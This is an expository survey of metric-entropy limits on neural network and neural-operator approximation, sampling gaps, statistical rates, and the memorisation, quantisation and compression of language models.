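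$$H\big(\text{operators on }K;\ \varepsilon\big)\ \ge\ 2^{\,H(K;\,6\varepsilon)} .$$

The proof adapts the tent argument, using functions in place of points. We choose many inputs that are far apart and let the operator have a small peak or dip at each one independently. Specifying the peak or dip takes one bit per input, and there are about 2^H(K) inputs.

The same formula describes the ordinary curse of dimensionality. Specifying a point in a d-dimensional cube to within ε takes about d log₂(1/ε) bits, and 2 to that power is ε^(−d). Specifying a function takes far more bits, so the exponent is much larger for an operator, whose inputs are functions.

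Suppose the inputs are functions on [0,1] with slope at most 1. For an error of 0.01, the 2⁴⁹ tent functions are just far enough apart that an operator can have either a peak or a dip slightly larger than 0.01 at each one. A code for the operators therefore needs at least 2⁴⁹ bits, or about 70 terabytes. For an error of 0.005, it needs at least 2⁹⁹ bits.

If the entropy of the inputs is at least of order ε^(−1/α), the operators need at least exp(cε^(−1/α)) bits for some positive constant c. This bound grows faster than every power of 1/ε, so no positive γ can serve as an exponent. For inputs with s derivatives on a d-dimensional domain, α is s/d.

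Averaging over random inputs helps only a little. If the inputs are sums of independent random terms whose standard deviations fall no faster than j^(−α), Lanthaler's lower bound becomes exp(cε^(−1/(α+1))).

Lanthaler's bound settles an apparent conflict between two earlier results. One showed that certain ReLU-based neural operators need exponentially many weights for some Lipschitz operators. The other showed that with special activation functions, a number of weights polynomial in 1/ε is enough. Because Lanthaler's bound holds for every activation function, the second construction uses fewer weights but must store exponentially many bits in them, much like the fixed-size networks that store a function in one integer.

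Lanthaler proves that this difficulty is typical. For any fixed sequence of architectures in which the n-th has n bits, the error for a *generic* operator does not fall faster than (log n)^(−α). "Generic" means that the exceptions form a topologically negligible set, which plays a role similar to a set of probability zero. For α = 1, halving the error at this rate requires squaring the number of bits. A version of the result for real-valued weights covers Fourier neural operators, a popular architecture that processes the input's frequencies. They need exponentially many weights for a generic Lipschitz operator.

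Restricting the problem to a smaller class can again avoid the curse of dimensionality. Lanthaler lists several classes that can be approximated efficiently, including holomorphic operators, which have convergent power series, and the solution operators of certain differential equations. No general theory yet covers all these examples.

The number of training examples needed is a separate question. *Towards Sharp Minimax Risk Bounds for Operator Learning* (2025) studies how accurately any estimator can recover a Lipschitz operator from a given number of noisy examples, regardless of architecture and computing time. Earlier work suggested that this task can require an extremely large number of examples. According to the paper, the difficulty depends on how the variation of the inputs is spread across directions.

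### Systems that gradually forget

A *dynamical system* here turns one sequence of numbers into another, one time step at a time, as an audio filter does. Its input is infinitely long, but many systems gradually forget the past. Pan, Hutter and Bölcskei (2024), in *Metric-Entropy Limits on the Approximation of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, describe the forgetting with weights w[0] ≥ w[1] ≥ ..., which lie between 0 and 1 and tend to zero. For two input sequences x and y, the outputs at time t may differ by at most

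$$\sup_{\tau\ge 0}\ w[\tau]\,\big|x[t-\tau]-y[t-\tau]\big| .$$

An input from τ steps ago therefore has an influence of at most w[τ]. The system applies the same rule at every time step and doesn't use future inputs, so a single function of the past inputs describes it.

If the inputs are between −1 and 1, the bounds of Pan and colleagues imply that every code with error ε needs at least

$$\prod_{\tau:\ w[\tau]>\varepsilon}\Big\lceil\frac{w[\tau]}{\varepsilon}\Big\rceil-1$$

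bits. The product has one factor for every time step that still matters, so a smaller error makes each factor larger and also adds new ones. The table shows this bound for two kinds of memory.

| Error ε | Influence halves at each step, w[τ] = 2^(−τ) | Influence fades slowly, w[τ] = 1/(τ + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 63 bits | 1,535 bits |
| 1/16 | 1,023 bits | 28 million bits |
| 1/32 | 32,767 bits | about 10¹⁶ bits |

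With the first kind, the number of bits at ε = 2^(−m) is about 2^(m(m+1)/2). This number grows faster than every power of 1/ε but much more slowly than the count for Lipschitz operators. With the second kind, the number of bits grows exponentially in 1/ε.

Pan and colleagues show that not many more bits are needed by placing a grid on the recent inputs and following a path that visits every grid point once, moving one step along one coordinate at a time. Each step then takes only a bounded number of bits, as in the zigzag code, but this grid has as many dimensions as there are time steps to remember.

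They then prove that *recurrent neural networks* match the entropy when memory fades exponentially or polynomially. Such a network applies the same ReLU network at every time step and feeds part of the output back in as its memory. Storing the recurrent network takes only the bits needed for that one ReLU network, however long the sequence is.

The match is coarse. These classes are so large that Pan and colleagues compare the logarithms of bit counts, or, for slowly fading memory, the logarithms of those logarithms. A network could therefore count as optimal while using ε^(−5) times as many bits as necessary with exponential fading, or the square of the necessary number with polynomial fading.

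Most of these bits describe nonlinear behaviour. *Metric Entropy Limits on Recurrent Neural Network Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2021), an earlier paper from Bölcskei's group, covers linear systems. If a system is linear and does the same thing at every time step, its response to a single pulse determines its response to every other input. The pulse response is a list of numbers, and only the first few matter when an input's influence halves at each step. At an error of 1/32, seven numbers totalling 42 bits are enough to describe any linear system in the first column of the table, while the nonlinear ones need at least 32,767 bits.

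## Does training find networks as small as the theory allows?

Both the lower bound on network size and the constructions that reach it concern methods for choosing a network that use full knowledge of the function f and any amount of computation. For example, if a class has an optimal dictionary of wavelets or shearlets, Bölcskei and colleagues choose the best dictionary elements for f and copy each one with a small subnetwork.

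Training uses only the values of f at some sample points, often with noise, and changes the weights step by step in directions that reduce the error on those samples. The samples may not contain enough information to identify a good small network, and even if they do, the gradient steps may lead to a different network.

### Two targets on a square

In their 2018 paper, Bölcskei and colleagues also tested how close stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, comes to their bound. They fixed the wiring in advance. Each network was a weighted sum of ReLU subnetworks. Each subnetwork had six nodes in its first layer, enough for two tent functions, which its second layer combined into a bump. Training changed the weights of the first and third layers but not the second. They took samples from an evenly spaced grid on the square [−1,1]² and varied the number of subnetworks between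 runs.

The first target had a jump along a straight line. The error fell faster than exponentially as the number of edges grew from about 100 to 200. The subnetworks with the largest output weights had become ridge functions whose orientation matched the line. They resembled ridgelets, a dictionary of ridge functions that represents this kind of target very efficiently.

The second target had a curved edge. M shearlets approximate such a target with an error of roughly order 1/M, so the theory predicts the same rate for a network with M edges that copies them. When Bölcskei and colleagues trained networks of different sizes, the error fell much more slowly than this. They then trained one large network with about 10,000 edges and refitted its output weights with the Lasso, a regression method that penalises the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients and so sets many of them to zero.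 When they kept only the subnetworks with the M largest coefficients, the error fell roughly as 1/M. Subnetworks that covered a large area reproduced the smooth parts of the image, while the smallest ones were concentrated along the curved edge, as shearlets are.

The successful procedure is close to M-term approximation. Training produced a dictionary of bumps adapted to the target, and the Lasso selected from it. The small networks came out of a much larger one, so training needed far more memory than storing the result.

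Two targets can't confirm the lower bound, which concerns the worst function in a class. The straight edge is an especially weak test. If z is the signed distance from the line, then ρ(nz) − ρ(nz − 1) is a ramp that gets steeper as n grows. This six-edge network approximates a jump from 0 to 1 arbitrarily well in the L² norm, so a perfect training method would hardly need more edges.

The curved edge is more informative because it shows that training followed by selection can match the predicted rate on at least one function, over roughly a tenfold range of sizes. The failure of plain training arguably matters more. A method achieves the rate for the class only if it achieves it for every function in the class, so one counterexample is enough to rule out plain training with the settings used. Other settings might have done better.

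### How much can pruning alone achieve?

Removing parts of a trained network is called *pruning*. Bit counts limit what pruning can achieve when the starting network doesn't depend on f, for example when its weights are random and the surviving weights are left unchanged. A starting network with N edges has at most 2^N pruned versions. The slope class in one variable needs at least 499,999 bits at an error of one millionth, so the starting network must have at least that many edges, however many digits its weights have.

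Starting with a larger network allows a smaller pruned network, but the minimum size falls slowly. There are at most (eN/M)^M ways to keep up to M of N edges. Even with a billion edges to choose from, some function in the class requires more than 30,000 of them at that error. This limit doesn't apply if training has already adapted the starting network to f, as in the 2018 experiment, because the surviving weights also carry information.

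### Spikes between the samples

Even a perfect training algorithm may not have enough samples to find a small network. Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds*, prove this about classes defined by how well networks approximate their members. Each class contains all functions on the d-dimensional unit cube that ReLU networks with n nonzero weights approximate to within n^(−α) in the maximum norm for every n, where α > 0 is fixed. The networks have at most L layers, with L at least 3, and their weights stay below a fixed bound.

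The code length of this class grows no faster than about ε^(−1/α), so for large α the class is very simple in bits. But the best error that any algorithm can guarantee from m exact samples is of order m^(−β), up to arbitrarily small changes in the exponent, with

$$\beta=\frac1d\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\lfloor L/2\rfloor}.$$

This holds for both deterministic and randomised algorithms, even with unlimited computing time. The table shows what halving the error requires with ten variables and three layers.

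| Approximation rate α | Weights multiply by | Samples multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | about 1 million |
| 2 | 1.4 | about 33,000 |
| 9 | 1.08 | about 2,200 |
| Tends to infinity | Tends to 1 | Tends to 1,024 |

No matter how well small networks approximate these functions, the number of samples needed grows at least like ε^(−d), as it does for functions known only to have slope at most 1.

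The reason is that the class contains tall, narrow spikes. If we divide the cube into 2m small cubes, at least m of them contain no sample. A spike inside an empty cube is zero at every sample, so the algorithm receives the same data for the spike and its negative. Whatever it returns, its error on one of the two is at least the height of the spike.

In the class with slope at most 1, a narrow spike has to be low. A network can make a spike much steeper, because every further pair of layers can multiply its height. With n weights and L layers, a spike of width w can have a height of up to order w·n^⌊L/2⌋. Networks with more weights than that reproduce the spike exactly. Smaller networks can output zero, which is accurate enough if the height is at most n^(−α). The tallest spike in the class therefore satisfies

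$$h=n^{-\alpha}=w\,n^{\lfloor L/2\rfloor},\qquad\text{so}\qquad h=w^{\alpha/(\alpha+\lfloor L/2\rfloor)}.$$

Since w is of order m^(−1/d), this gives the exponent β. For ten variables, three layers and α = 1, a spike of height 0.01 takes about 100 weights and has a width of about 1/10,000. Ruling out all such spikes takes about 10⁴⁰ samples, ignoring constants.

If depth is unlimited, the spikes don't have to get lower as they get narrower, and no algorithm achieves any positive β in the maximum norm. Grohs and Voigtlaender also point out that penalising large weights during training, a common precaution against overfitting, doesn't close the gap. Sobolev classes have no such gap, since their exponent for exact samples equals their exponent for bits.

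A missed spike matters less in the L² norm because it occupies so little volume. Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025) prove in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* that β is at most about 1/p + 1/d for error in the L^p norm. In L² with ten variables, halving the error therefore takes at least about 3.2 times as many samples, however large α is. Grohs and Voigtlaender show that some algorithm reaches an exponent of at least 1/(2 + 2/α), which approaches ½ in every dimension as α grows, but they don't show that it runs in a reasonable time.

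For neural operators, Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner show that the exponent can be at most 1/p for average error. If the error has to be small for every input in a compact set, no positive exponent is possible.

All these limits assume we know only that small networks approximate f well. If we also know that f has a bounded slope, for instance, the tallest spikes are impossible. So the results show that a good approximation rate is not enough to make a function easy to learn, but they don't show that training fails on the functions people care about.

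### What the optimal exponent says about noisy data

If the samples are noisy, the code length of a class determines how accurately anyone can estimate a function from it. Suppose we have n samples, each equal to g(x) plus Gaussian noise of a fixed size, at random points x. Yuhong Yang and Andrew Barron proved in 1999 that, for a bounded class with metric entropy H and under a mild condition, the best root-mean-square error κ is of the order given by

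$$n\,\kappa^2=H(\kappa).$$

Ou and Bölcskei use this equation to connect estimation with approximation. Two functions a distance κ apart give values that differ by about κ, so with noise of size 1, one sample provides on the order of κ² bits towards telling them apart. The n samples must provide the H(κ) bits that describe the function.

If H(κ) grows like κ^(−1/γ\*), solving the equation gives

$$\kappa^2\ \text{of order}\ n^{-2\gamma^*/(2\gamma^*+1)} .$$

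For the class of one-variable functions with slope at most 1, γ\* is 1 and the squared error is of order n^(−2/3). At an error of 0.01, the function takes about 100 bits to describe and each sample provides about 1/10,000 of a bit, so we need about a million samples, ignoring constants. Without noise, 50 evenly spaced samples are enough, since every point of [0,1] is then within 0.01 of a sample.

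In general, halving κ multiplies the number of bits by 2^(1/γ\*) and the number of samples by four times as much.

| Class | γ\* | Best squared error | Samples multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two derivatives in L², one variable | 2 | n^(−4/5) | 5.7 |
| Slope at most 1, one variable | 1 | n^(−2/3) | 8 |
| Binary tree of two-variable functions, slope at most 1 | 1/2 | n^(−1/2) | 16 |
| Slope at most 1, ten variables | 1/10 | n^(−1/6) | 4,096 |

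Noise limits accuracy even for very simple classes. As γ\* tends to infinity, κ approaches the order n^(−1/2), the usual rate for estimating a single number. The network classes above have the same exponent for large α when the error is measured in L² and the depth grows slowly without limit, even though their samples are exact. Removing the noise therefore hardly improves the rate for those classes.

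### Networks that reach these rates

A family of networks reaches the best rate if it approximates the class well enough without containing too many different functions. Ou and Bölcskei consider the network in a family F that fits the samples best. They bound its expected squared error by a constant times

$$\varepsilon^2+\frac{H(F,\varepsilon^2)+1}{n},$$

where ε is the distance from the true function to the nearest network in F, and H(F, ε²) is the metric entropy of the family at radius ε² in the maximum norm. A larger family reduces the first term but increases the second.

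For the slope class, the networks have constant width, weights up to 1 and a depth L of order n^(1/6), and their output is clipped to the interval from −1 to 1. The approximation error is then of order L^(−2), or n^(−1/3), and the entropy is of order L², or n^(1/3), so the squared error and the entropy divided by n are both of order n^(−2/3). Ignoring constants, a million samples give a depth of about 10, an error of 0.01 and an entropy of 100 bits. The best earlier result for networks had an extra factor of (log n)⁶, which is about seven million for a million samples if the logarithm is natural.

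More generally, a family whose entropy matches that of the class up to logarithmic factors also achieves the best statistical error up to logarithmic factors. Ou and Bölcskei show this for both networks and sums of dictionary elements.

Ko and Huo (2024), in *Universal Consistency of Wide and Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, prove a similar result for classification, where the samples have labels 0 or 1. Each function in the class gives the probability that a point x has label 1, and the goal is to make few more mistakes than the best possible classifier. They show that the excess error of networks shrinks at the best achievable rate, up to logarithmic factors, if networks represent the class optimally and a condition linking the two exponents holds.

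One of their examples is a Besov ball with no further assumption about the labels. The excess is then of order n^(−γ\*/(2γ\*+1)), and the network needs about n^(1/(2γ\*+1)) edges. For γ\* = 1 and a million samples, the excess is about 1% and the network needs about 100 edges, again leaving out constants. Approximating the probability to within 0.01 takes about the same number of edges, so the best-fitting network is no larger than approximation theory requires.

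These theorems concern idealised estimators, not gradient descent. Ou and Bölcskei assume we can find the network with the smallest error on the samples, and explicitly ignore the effect of the optimisation algorithm. Their general bound also allows an error slightly above this minimum, by an amount of order ε², but they don't prove that training gets that close.

In their first theorem on rates, Ko and Huo minimise the number of misclassified samples. Gradient descent can't do this directly, because a small change to the weights usually leaves that number unchanged, which makes the gradient zero. Their second theorem uses the logistic loss, which has useful gradients. They call minimising such a convex loss feasible, but the logistic loss is convex in the network's output, not in its weights, so gradient descent may still stop short of the minimum.

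### What gradient descent provably finds

Some recent theorems do cover gradient descent. Kohler (2025), in *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network*, studies a sum of very many small sigmoid networks with random starting weights, all trained together. For functions of smoothness p in d variables, with p at least ½, the expected squared error is of order

$$n^{-\frac{2p}{2p+d}+\delta}$$

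for any fixed δ > 0, provided that the starting weights, the step size and the number of steps are suitable. Since γ\* is p/d, this is almost the best possible rate.

The trained network in this theorem has many more weights than there are samples. With a million samples and p = d = 1, it has more than a million weights, whereas about 100 edges would be enough for an approximation of the same accuracy. It avoids overfitting because its weights stay bounded during training, which keeps it within a set of functions with a limited covering number. Gradient descent therefore finds a network that needs few bits even though it has many weights.

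Kohler notes that several papers around 2019 proved that gradient descent can bring very large networks to the smallest possible training error. Kohler and Krzyżak later showed, however, that the resulting estimates can do badly on new data.

Other proofs rely on large networks whose weights barely move during training. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) includes a lemma showing that a wide network is almost linear in its weights near the starting point, which makes training much easier to analyse. *Gradient Descent with Projection Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks for Learning Low-Degree Polynomials* (2026) obtains a nearly optimal rate for low-degree polynomials, but its proof requires a width of order T^(15/2) for T training steps, ignoring other factors. For a hundred steps, that is 10¹⁵ neurons. These widths come from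 the proof technique, and training may work in practice with far fewer neurons.

Kohler also shows that training only the output weights gives the same rate. This works because fixed neurons approximate a class defined only by smoothness well enough. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether gradient descent can adapt the neurons to the target. That adaptation gives networks their advantage on the Barron class, and it is where plain training fell short on the curved edge.

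Selection may again be a way to get from a large trained network to a small one. *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data* (2026) describes related work by Kohler and Krzyżak in which gradient descent in effect selects a subset of the parallel networks, much as the Lasso did in 2018. But an error bound for the sum of all the networks doesn't limit how many must remain after pruning. To show that training followed by pruning reaches the minimum size, a theorem would also have to bound that number for every function in the class.

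## What do the bounds say about large trained models?

The counting step behind the lower bounds also applies to large trained models. A model stored in B bits computes one of at most 2^B functions, whatever its architecture and training. For example, a language model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 128 billion bits.

The optimal exponent is harder to apply to large trained models because it depends on the function class and the norm used to measure error. A language model maps a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, to a probability for every possible next token. Nobody has specified which set of such functions a model should be able to approximate, how to measure the error, or how large the constants would be.

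Researchers do fit power laws to the performance of language models. A common form is

$$\text{loss}=A\,N^{-\alpha}+B\,D^{-\beta}+E,$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The loss is the *cross-entropy*, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The exponent α looks like an optimal exponent, but the loss is an average over text from one source, not a worst case over a class, and N counts parameters, not bits. Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026), in *1-Bit Wonder*, fitted a version of this law to models with two different formats for rounded weights. They found an α of about 0.63 for one format and 0.55 for the other. An optimal exponent would be the same for both, since it depends only on the class and the norm.

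### Filling a model with random facts

It is easier to measure how many bits a trained model holds. Suppose a table has N questions, and each answer is one of T equally likely options. By the same counting step, a family of models that can learn every such table perfectly needs at least N log₂ T bits per model. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) prove a version of this bound that allows for errors. They point out that no such bound exists for one fixed table, because someone could build that table into the architecture.

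The training data were made-up biographies, with about 48 random bits per person in addition to the name. Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a trained model gives a sequence probability p, anyone who has the model can encode the sequence in about −log₂ p bits. Subtracting this length from 704 gives the information that the model holds about the sequence. The researchers trained each model on larger and larger datasets, summed this information over each dataset, and took the largest total as the model's capacity. The table shows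 four of the 16 model shapes for which they compared 16-bit and 32-bit training.

| Layers | Width | Parameters | Bits stored (16-bit) | Per parameter (16-bit) | Per parameter (32-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 1.33 million | 3.83 million | 2.88 | 3.12 |
| 2 | 128 | 0.67 million | 2.60 million | 3.89 | 3.99 |
| 4 | 256 | 3.70 million | 13.0 million | 3.51 | 3.68 |
| 8 | 256 | 6.86 million | 25.1 million | 3.65 | 3.96 |
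| Average of all 16 | | | | 3.51 | 3.83 |

Doubling the number of bits per weight raised the average capacity by only 9%. The capacity figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the weights that store the most information.

The number of bits per parameter also depends on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* finds only 0.78 bits per parameter for Transformers that memorise random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) finds at least 2 bits per added parameter when small sets of extra weights are attached to an existing language model with 1.5 billion parameters.

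A newer study is consistent with these figures when all of a model's parameters are counted. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the narrowest one-layer model that can memorise a given number of random facts. The required width grows only logarithmically with that number. Their largest dataset has 49,920 facts of about 14 bits each, or 700,000 bits in total, and a model with 4,617 parameters outside its embedding table memorises all of them. Those parameters can't hold all the information, because each is a 32-bit number and would have to store about 152 bits. The rest is in the embedding table, which has a row of numbers for every entity and relation and contains 99% of all the parameters. Counting everything, they find between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter on their six largest datasets.

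None of these models comes close to the storage that bit extraction makes possible. Basareh and colleagues cite a theorem by Kajitsuka and Sato that a Transformer can memorise N facts with only about √N parameters, ignoring logarithms, so each parameter would have to hold about √N bits. Adding depth didn't help much in their experiments. At a fixed width of 8, the number of facts stored grew more slowly than the number of layers, although the deeper models might have stored more with longer training.

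### Why capacity is not an approximation rate

A random table has no structure, so a model can only store its entries one by one. The designer of the test chooses the bit count N log₂ T and can make it large enough to fill the model. An approximation rate describes how quickly the error falls as a network grows, and it depends on the regularities that the functions in a class share. Two classes can have very different exponents even when the same networks, with the same capacity, approximate both.

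Real text does have regularities. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per token, so it can store only a tiny fraction of its training text word for word and has to predict the rest from patterns. In their own experiments on text, test loss began to fall steadily only once the dataset held more information than the model could store.

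### How many bits per weight does a trained model need?

Some large models keep most of their ability at about four bits per weight. In *SelfQuant* (Zhang and Li, 2026), the language model Qwen3.8-27B compressed itself. Several sessions of the model examined its weights and wrote programs that gave different parts 2, 3, 4, 8 or 16 bits per weight. With an average of 3.88 bits in its linear layers, the compressed model scored 80.1% on competition mathematics problems, compared with 82.2% at 16 bits. Rounding each weight to the nearest 4-bit value gave 74.5%, and GPTQ, which adjusts other weights to compensate for each rounding error, gave 79.3%. Rounding weights separately is nearly optimal for a method that has to work for every network of a given size, but for this network it was clearly worse than the other two methods.

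Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, fitted a formula for the effect of rounding to more than 465 training runs. Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, write the added loss from rounding after training as

$$C\,D^{\gamma_D}N^{-\gamma_N}e^{-P/\gamma},$$

where P is the number of bits per weight. The error bound in the worst-case rounding formula also falls exponentially with the number of digits. But that bound grows with the size of the network, while the measured penalty is smaller for larger models trained on the same data. The penalty grows with the amount of training data, so extra training can even make the rounded model worse. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more data packs more information into its weights, which makes rounding more harmful.

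Training can also take the rounding into account from early on. In their fits, Maskey and colleagues treat N parameters with P bits each as equivalent to

$$N\big(1-e^{-P/\gamma}\big)$$

parameters at full precision, with γ about 3.3 bits for their better format and 3.7 for the other. They also trained three models whose weights all take up about 7.8 gigabytes.

| Parameters | Bits per weight | Full-precision equivalent, by the formula | Knowledge (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8K) | Programming (HumanEval) |
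|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 16 | 4.0 billion | 33.2 | 27.9 | 12.8 |
| 12 billion | 4.25 | 8.7 billion | 50.9 | 48.5 | 15.2 |
| 31 billion | 1.25 | 9.7 billion | 51.6 | 45.3 | 18.3 |

Both low-precision models beat the 16-bit model on all twelve benchmarks. The three models need the same memory, but the larger ones take more computation to train.

For small P, the formula gives approximately NP/γ, so only the total number of bits matters, as in the proper-quantisation regime for the slope class. For large P, it approaches N and extra digits stop helping, as in over-quantisation. This resemblance doesn't mean the theory predicts the measurements, because in the theory the point where extra digits stop helping rises with depth, whereas γ is a fitted constant. The fitted formula also has no under-quantisation regime, and it describes average loss after training, whereas the theory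 describes the best network for the hardest function.

Kim and colleagues argue that rounding during training adds an error that more parameters or data don't remove. In their example, a weight θ is trained to minimise (θ − ¼)², but the model uses θ rounded to a whole number. The best rounded value is 0, with a loss of 1/16. Training computes the gradient at the rounded value and uses it to update the unrounded θ. If θ starts at ½, it rounds to 1, and the first step moves it below ½. It then rounds to 0, where the gradient is a third as large and has the opposite sign, so three more steps bring it back to ½ and the cycle repeats. The rounded weight equals 1 a quarter of the time, so the average loss stays at 3/16 however long training lasts.

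Under-quantised networks also have an error that extra width cannot remove, because their coarse weights cannot produce the right output. In this example, however, the best value, 0, was available. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* shows that, in a simplified linear model, low-precision training both adds an error and reduces the effective number of parameters and amount of data.

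In practice, such training can increase the loss only slightly. Kim and colleagues trained a 430-million-parameter model using 4-bit numbers to compute both outputs and gradients, and it reached a loss of 3.280 instead of 3.245.

### Deleting weights

Pruning also does limited damage up to a point. In *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models*, Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty (2025) tested three pruning methods on ten models with 1.3 to 30 billion parameters. They could predict the performance loss from the pruning ratio and the original performance, but found thresholds beyond which recovery is infeasible. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) describes the damage before such a threshold with a power law. In this law, deleted weights count according to how much they matter for a particular capability.

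Neither result translates directly into bits, because the file must also record which weights remain. Deleting half the weights of a 4-bit model in an irregular pattern saves only about a quarter of the memory.

### Three different code lengths

Three quantities are easy to confuse: the minimax code length of a class, the shortest description length of one trained model, and the code length of data compressed with that model. We can compare them using the functions on [0,1] with slope at most 1.

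Suppose we have a million measurements of f(x) = x at random points, with noise of size 1, recorded to the nearest 0.1. We fit a network with 200 weights of 16 bits each, and it happens to compute f exactly.

| Quantity | Bits |
|---|---|
| Minimax code length of the class at error 0.01 | Between 49 and 107 |
| The network's weights as stored | 3,200 |
| Shortest description of the network's function, if the code reserves the word "0" for it | 1 |
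| The million measurements, for someone who knows f and the points | About 5.4 million |

The last number is so large because of the noise, which takes about 5.4 bits per measurement however simple f is.

The *minimum description length* principle is to choose the model that gives the shortest combined description of the model and the data. If f has no special short code word, the zigzag code describes it to within 0.01 in 107 bits. This error adds at most 72 bits to the code for the million measurements. Halving the error would take 101 more bits for f and save at most 54 bits on the data, so it would make the total longer. The equation nκ² = H(κ) for the best statistical error expresses the same balance.

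Describing a large network's weights explicitly is often wasteful. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain an alternative called *prequential* coding. The sender encodes each batch of data using a model trained on the earlier batches. The receiver decodes each batch and repeats the same training, so both end up with the trained model without the sender transmitting any weights. The *regret* is the total code length minus the length of the data's code under the final model. Yang and colleagues prove that if the final model fits the training labels almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper bound on a description length of the model. In their experiments on two sets of images, the regret's correlation with the generalisation error was above 0.9.

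Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, object that the regret isn't the length of a code for the model alone. Their method trains a student model on samples that the student generates. For each batch, the sender and receiver can generate the same numbered list of candidates. The sender uses a teacher model, which only the sender has, to choose a candidate, and transmits its number. This takes few bits if the student's predictions are already close to the teacher's.

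Qiu and colleagues trained models with 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens. The prequential code was longer than the 3.2 billion bits needed to store the weights at 32 bits each, but their new code was shorter than the 400 million bits needed at 4 bits each. At the same loss, larger models had shorter codes. Finding the right candidate takes too long for the method to be practical, so Qiu and colleagues calculated the code lengths without transmitting any models.

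Like the one-bit code for f(x) = x, a short code for one model gives no lower bound for a class.

### From short codes to generalisation

A short description of a trained model can guarantee that it does almost as well on new data. For any one model chosen in advance, the probability that its error rate on n random examples is at least t below its true error rate is at most e^(−2nt²). There are at most 2^L models with L-bit descriptions, which multiplies this probability by at most 2^L. With probability at least 1 − δ, a model with an L-bit description therefore satisfies

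$$\text{true error}\le\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{L\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

With a million examples and δ = 5%, a 3,200-bit description limits the gap to 3.3 percentage points, and a 107-bit description limits it to 0.6 points. We must fix the code before seeing the data, because otherwise we could give the final model a one-bit code word.

For language models, *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) obtained a related bound by quantising the weights. Qiu and colleagues improve it with their shorter codes, which come to about 1 bit per parameter for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and leaving out a term for the variance of the loss, the bound on the gap is then about 0.6. At 4 bits per parameter it would be about 2.0. (Guessing every token with equal probability gives a loss of 10.8.)

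These guarantees haven't yet led to a dependable training method. According to *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025), penalties based on description length don't reliably improve generalisation.

### Applying the minimax theory to a real task

Applying the minimax theory to language would require choosing a class of targets and a way to measure error. The class could be many versions of one task, such as answering questions about different possible companies. A packing of these versions would give a lower bound on the bits needed, and an explicit code for the whole class would give an upper bound.

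One would then have to repeat this for ever smaller errors, because an exponent is meaningful only if the number of bits grows roughly like a power of 1/ε over a wide range. The random-fact tests provide a bit count for perfect recall, but they don't show how that count would grow with accuracy on a structured task.

Comparing trained models with this limit would require finding the smallest model, in bits, that achieves each error level even on the hardest versions. Neither average loss on a benchmark nor the size of one model that works well provides this. The experiment would also have to separate limits of storage from limits of training, which already matter for small networks on toy targets.

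Another difficulty is that the minimax theory doesn't limit how long the encoder and decoder can compute. A pseudorandom number generator can turn a short seed into a long sequence that looks random to any observer with limited computing time. The sequence has a short code, but a model learning it from examples may only be able to memorise it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of information that counts only the structure an observer with limited computation can learn. This measure may be more relevant to a large trained model than the minimax code length, but it wouldn't give the same lower bound for every possible network.
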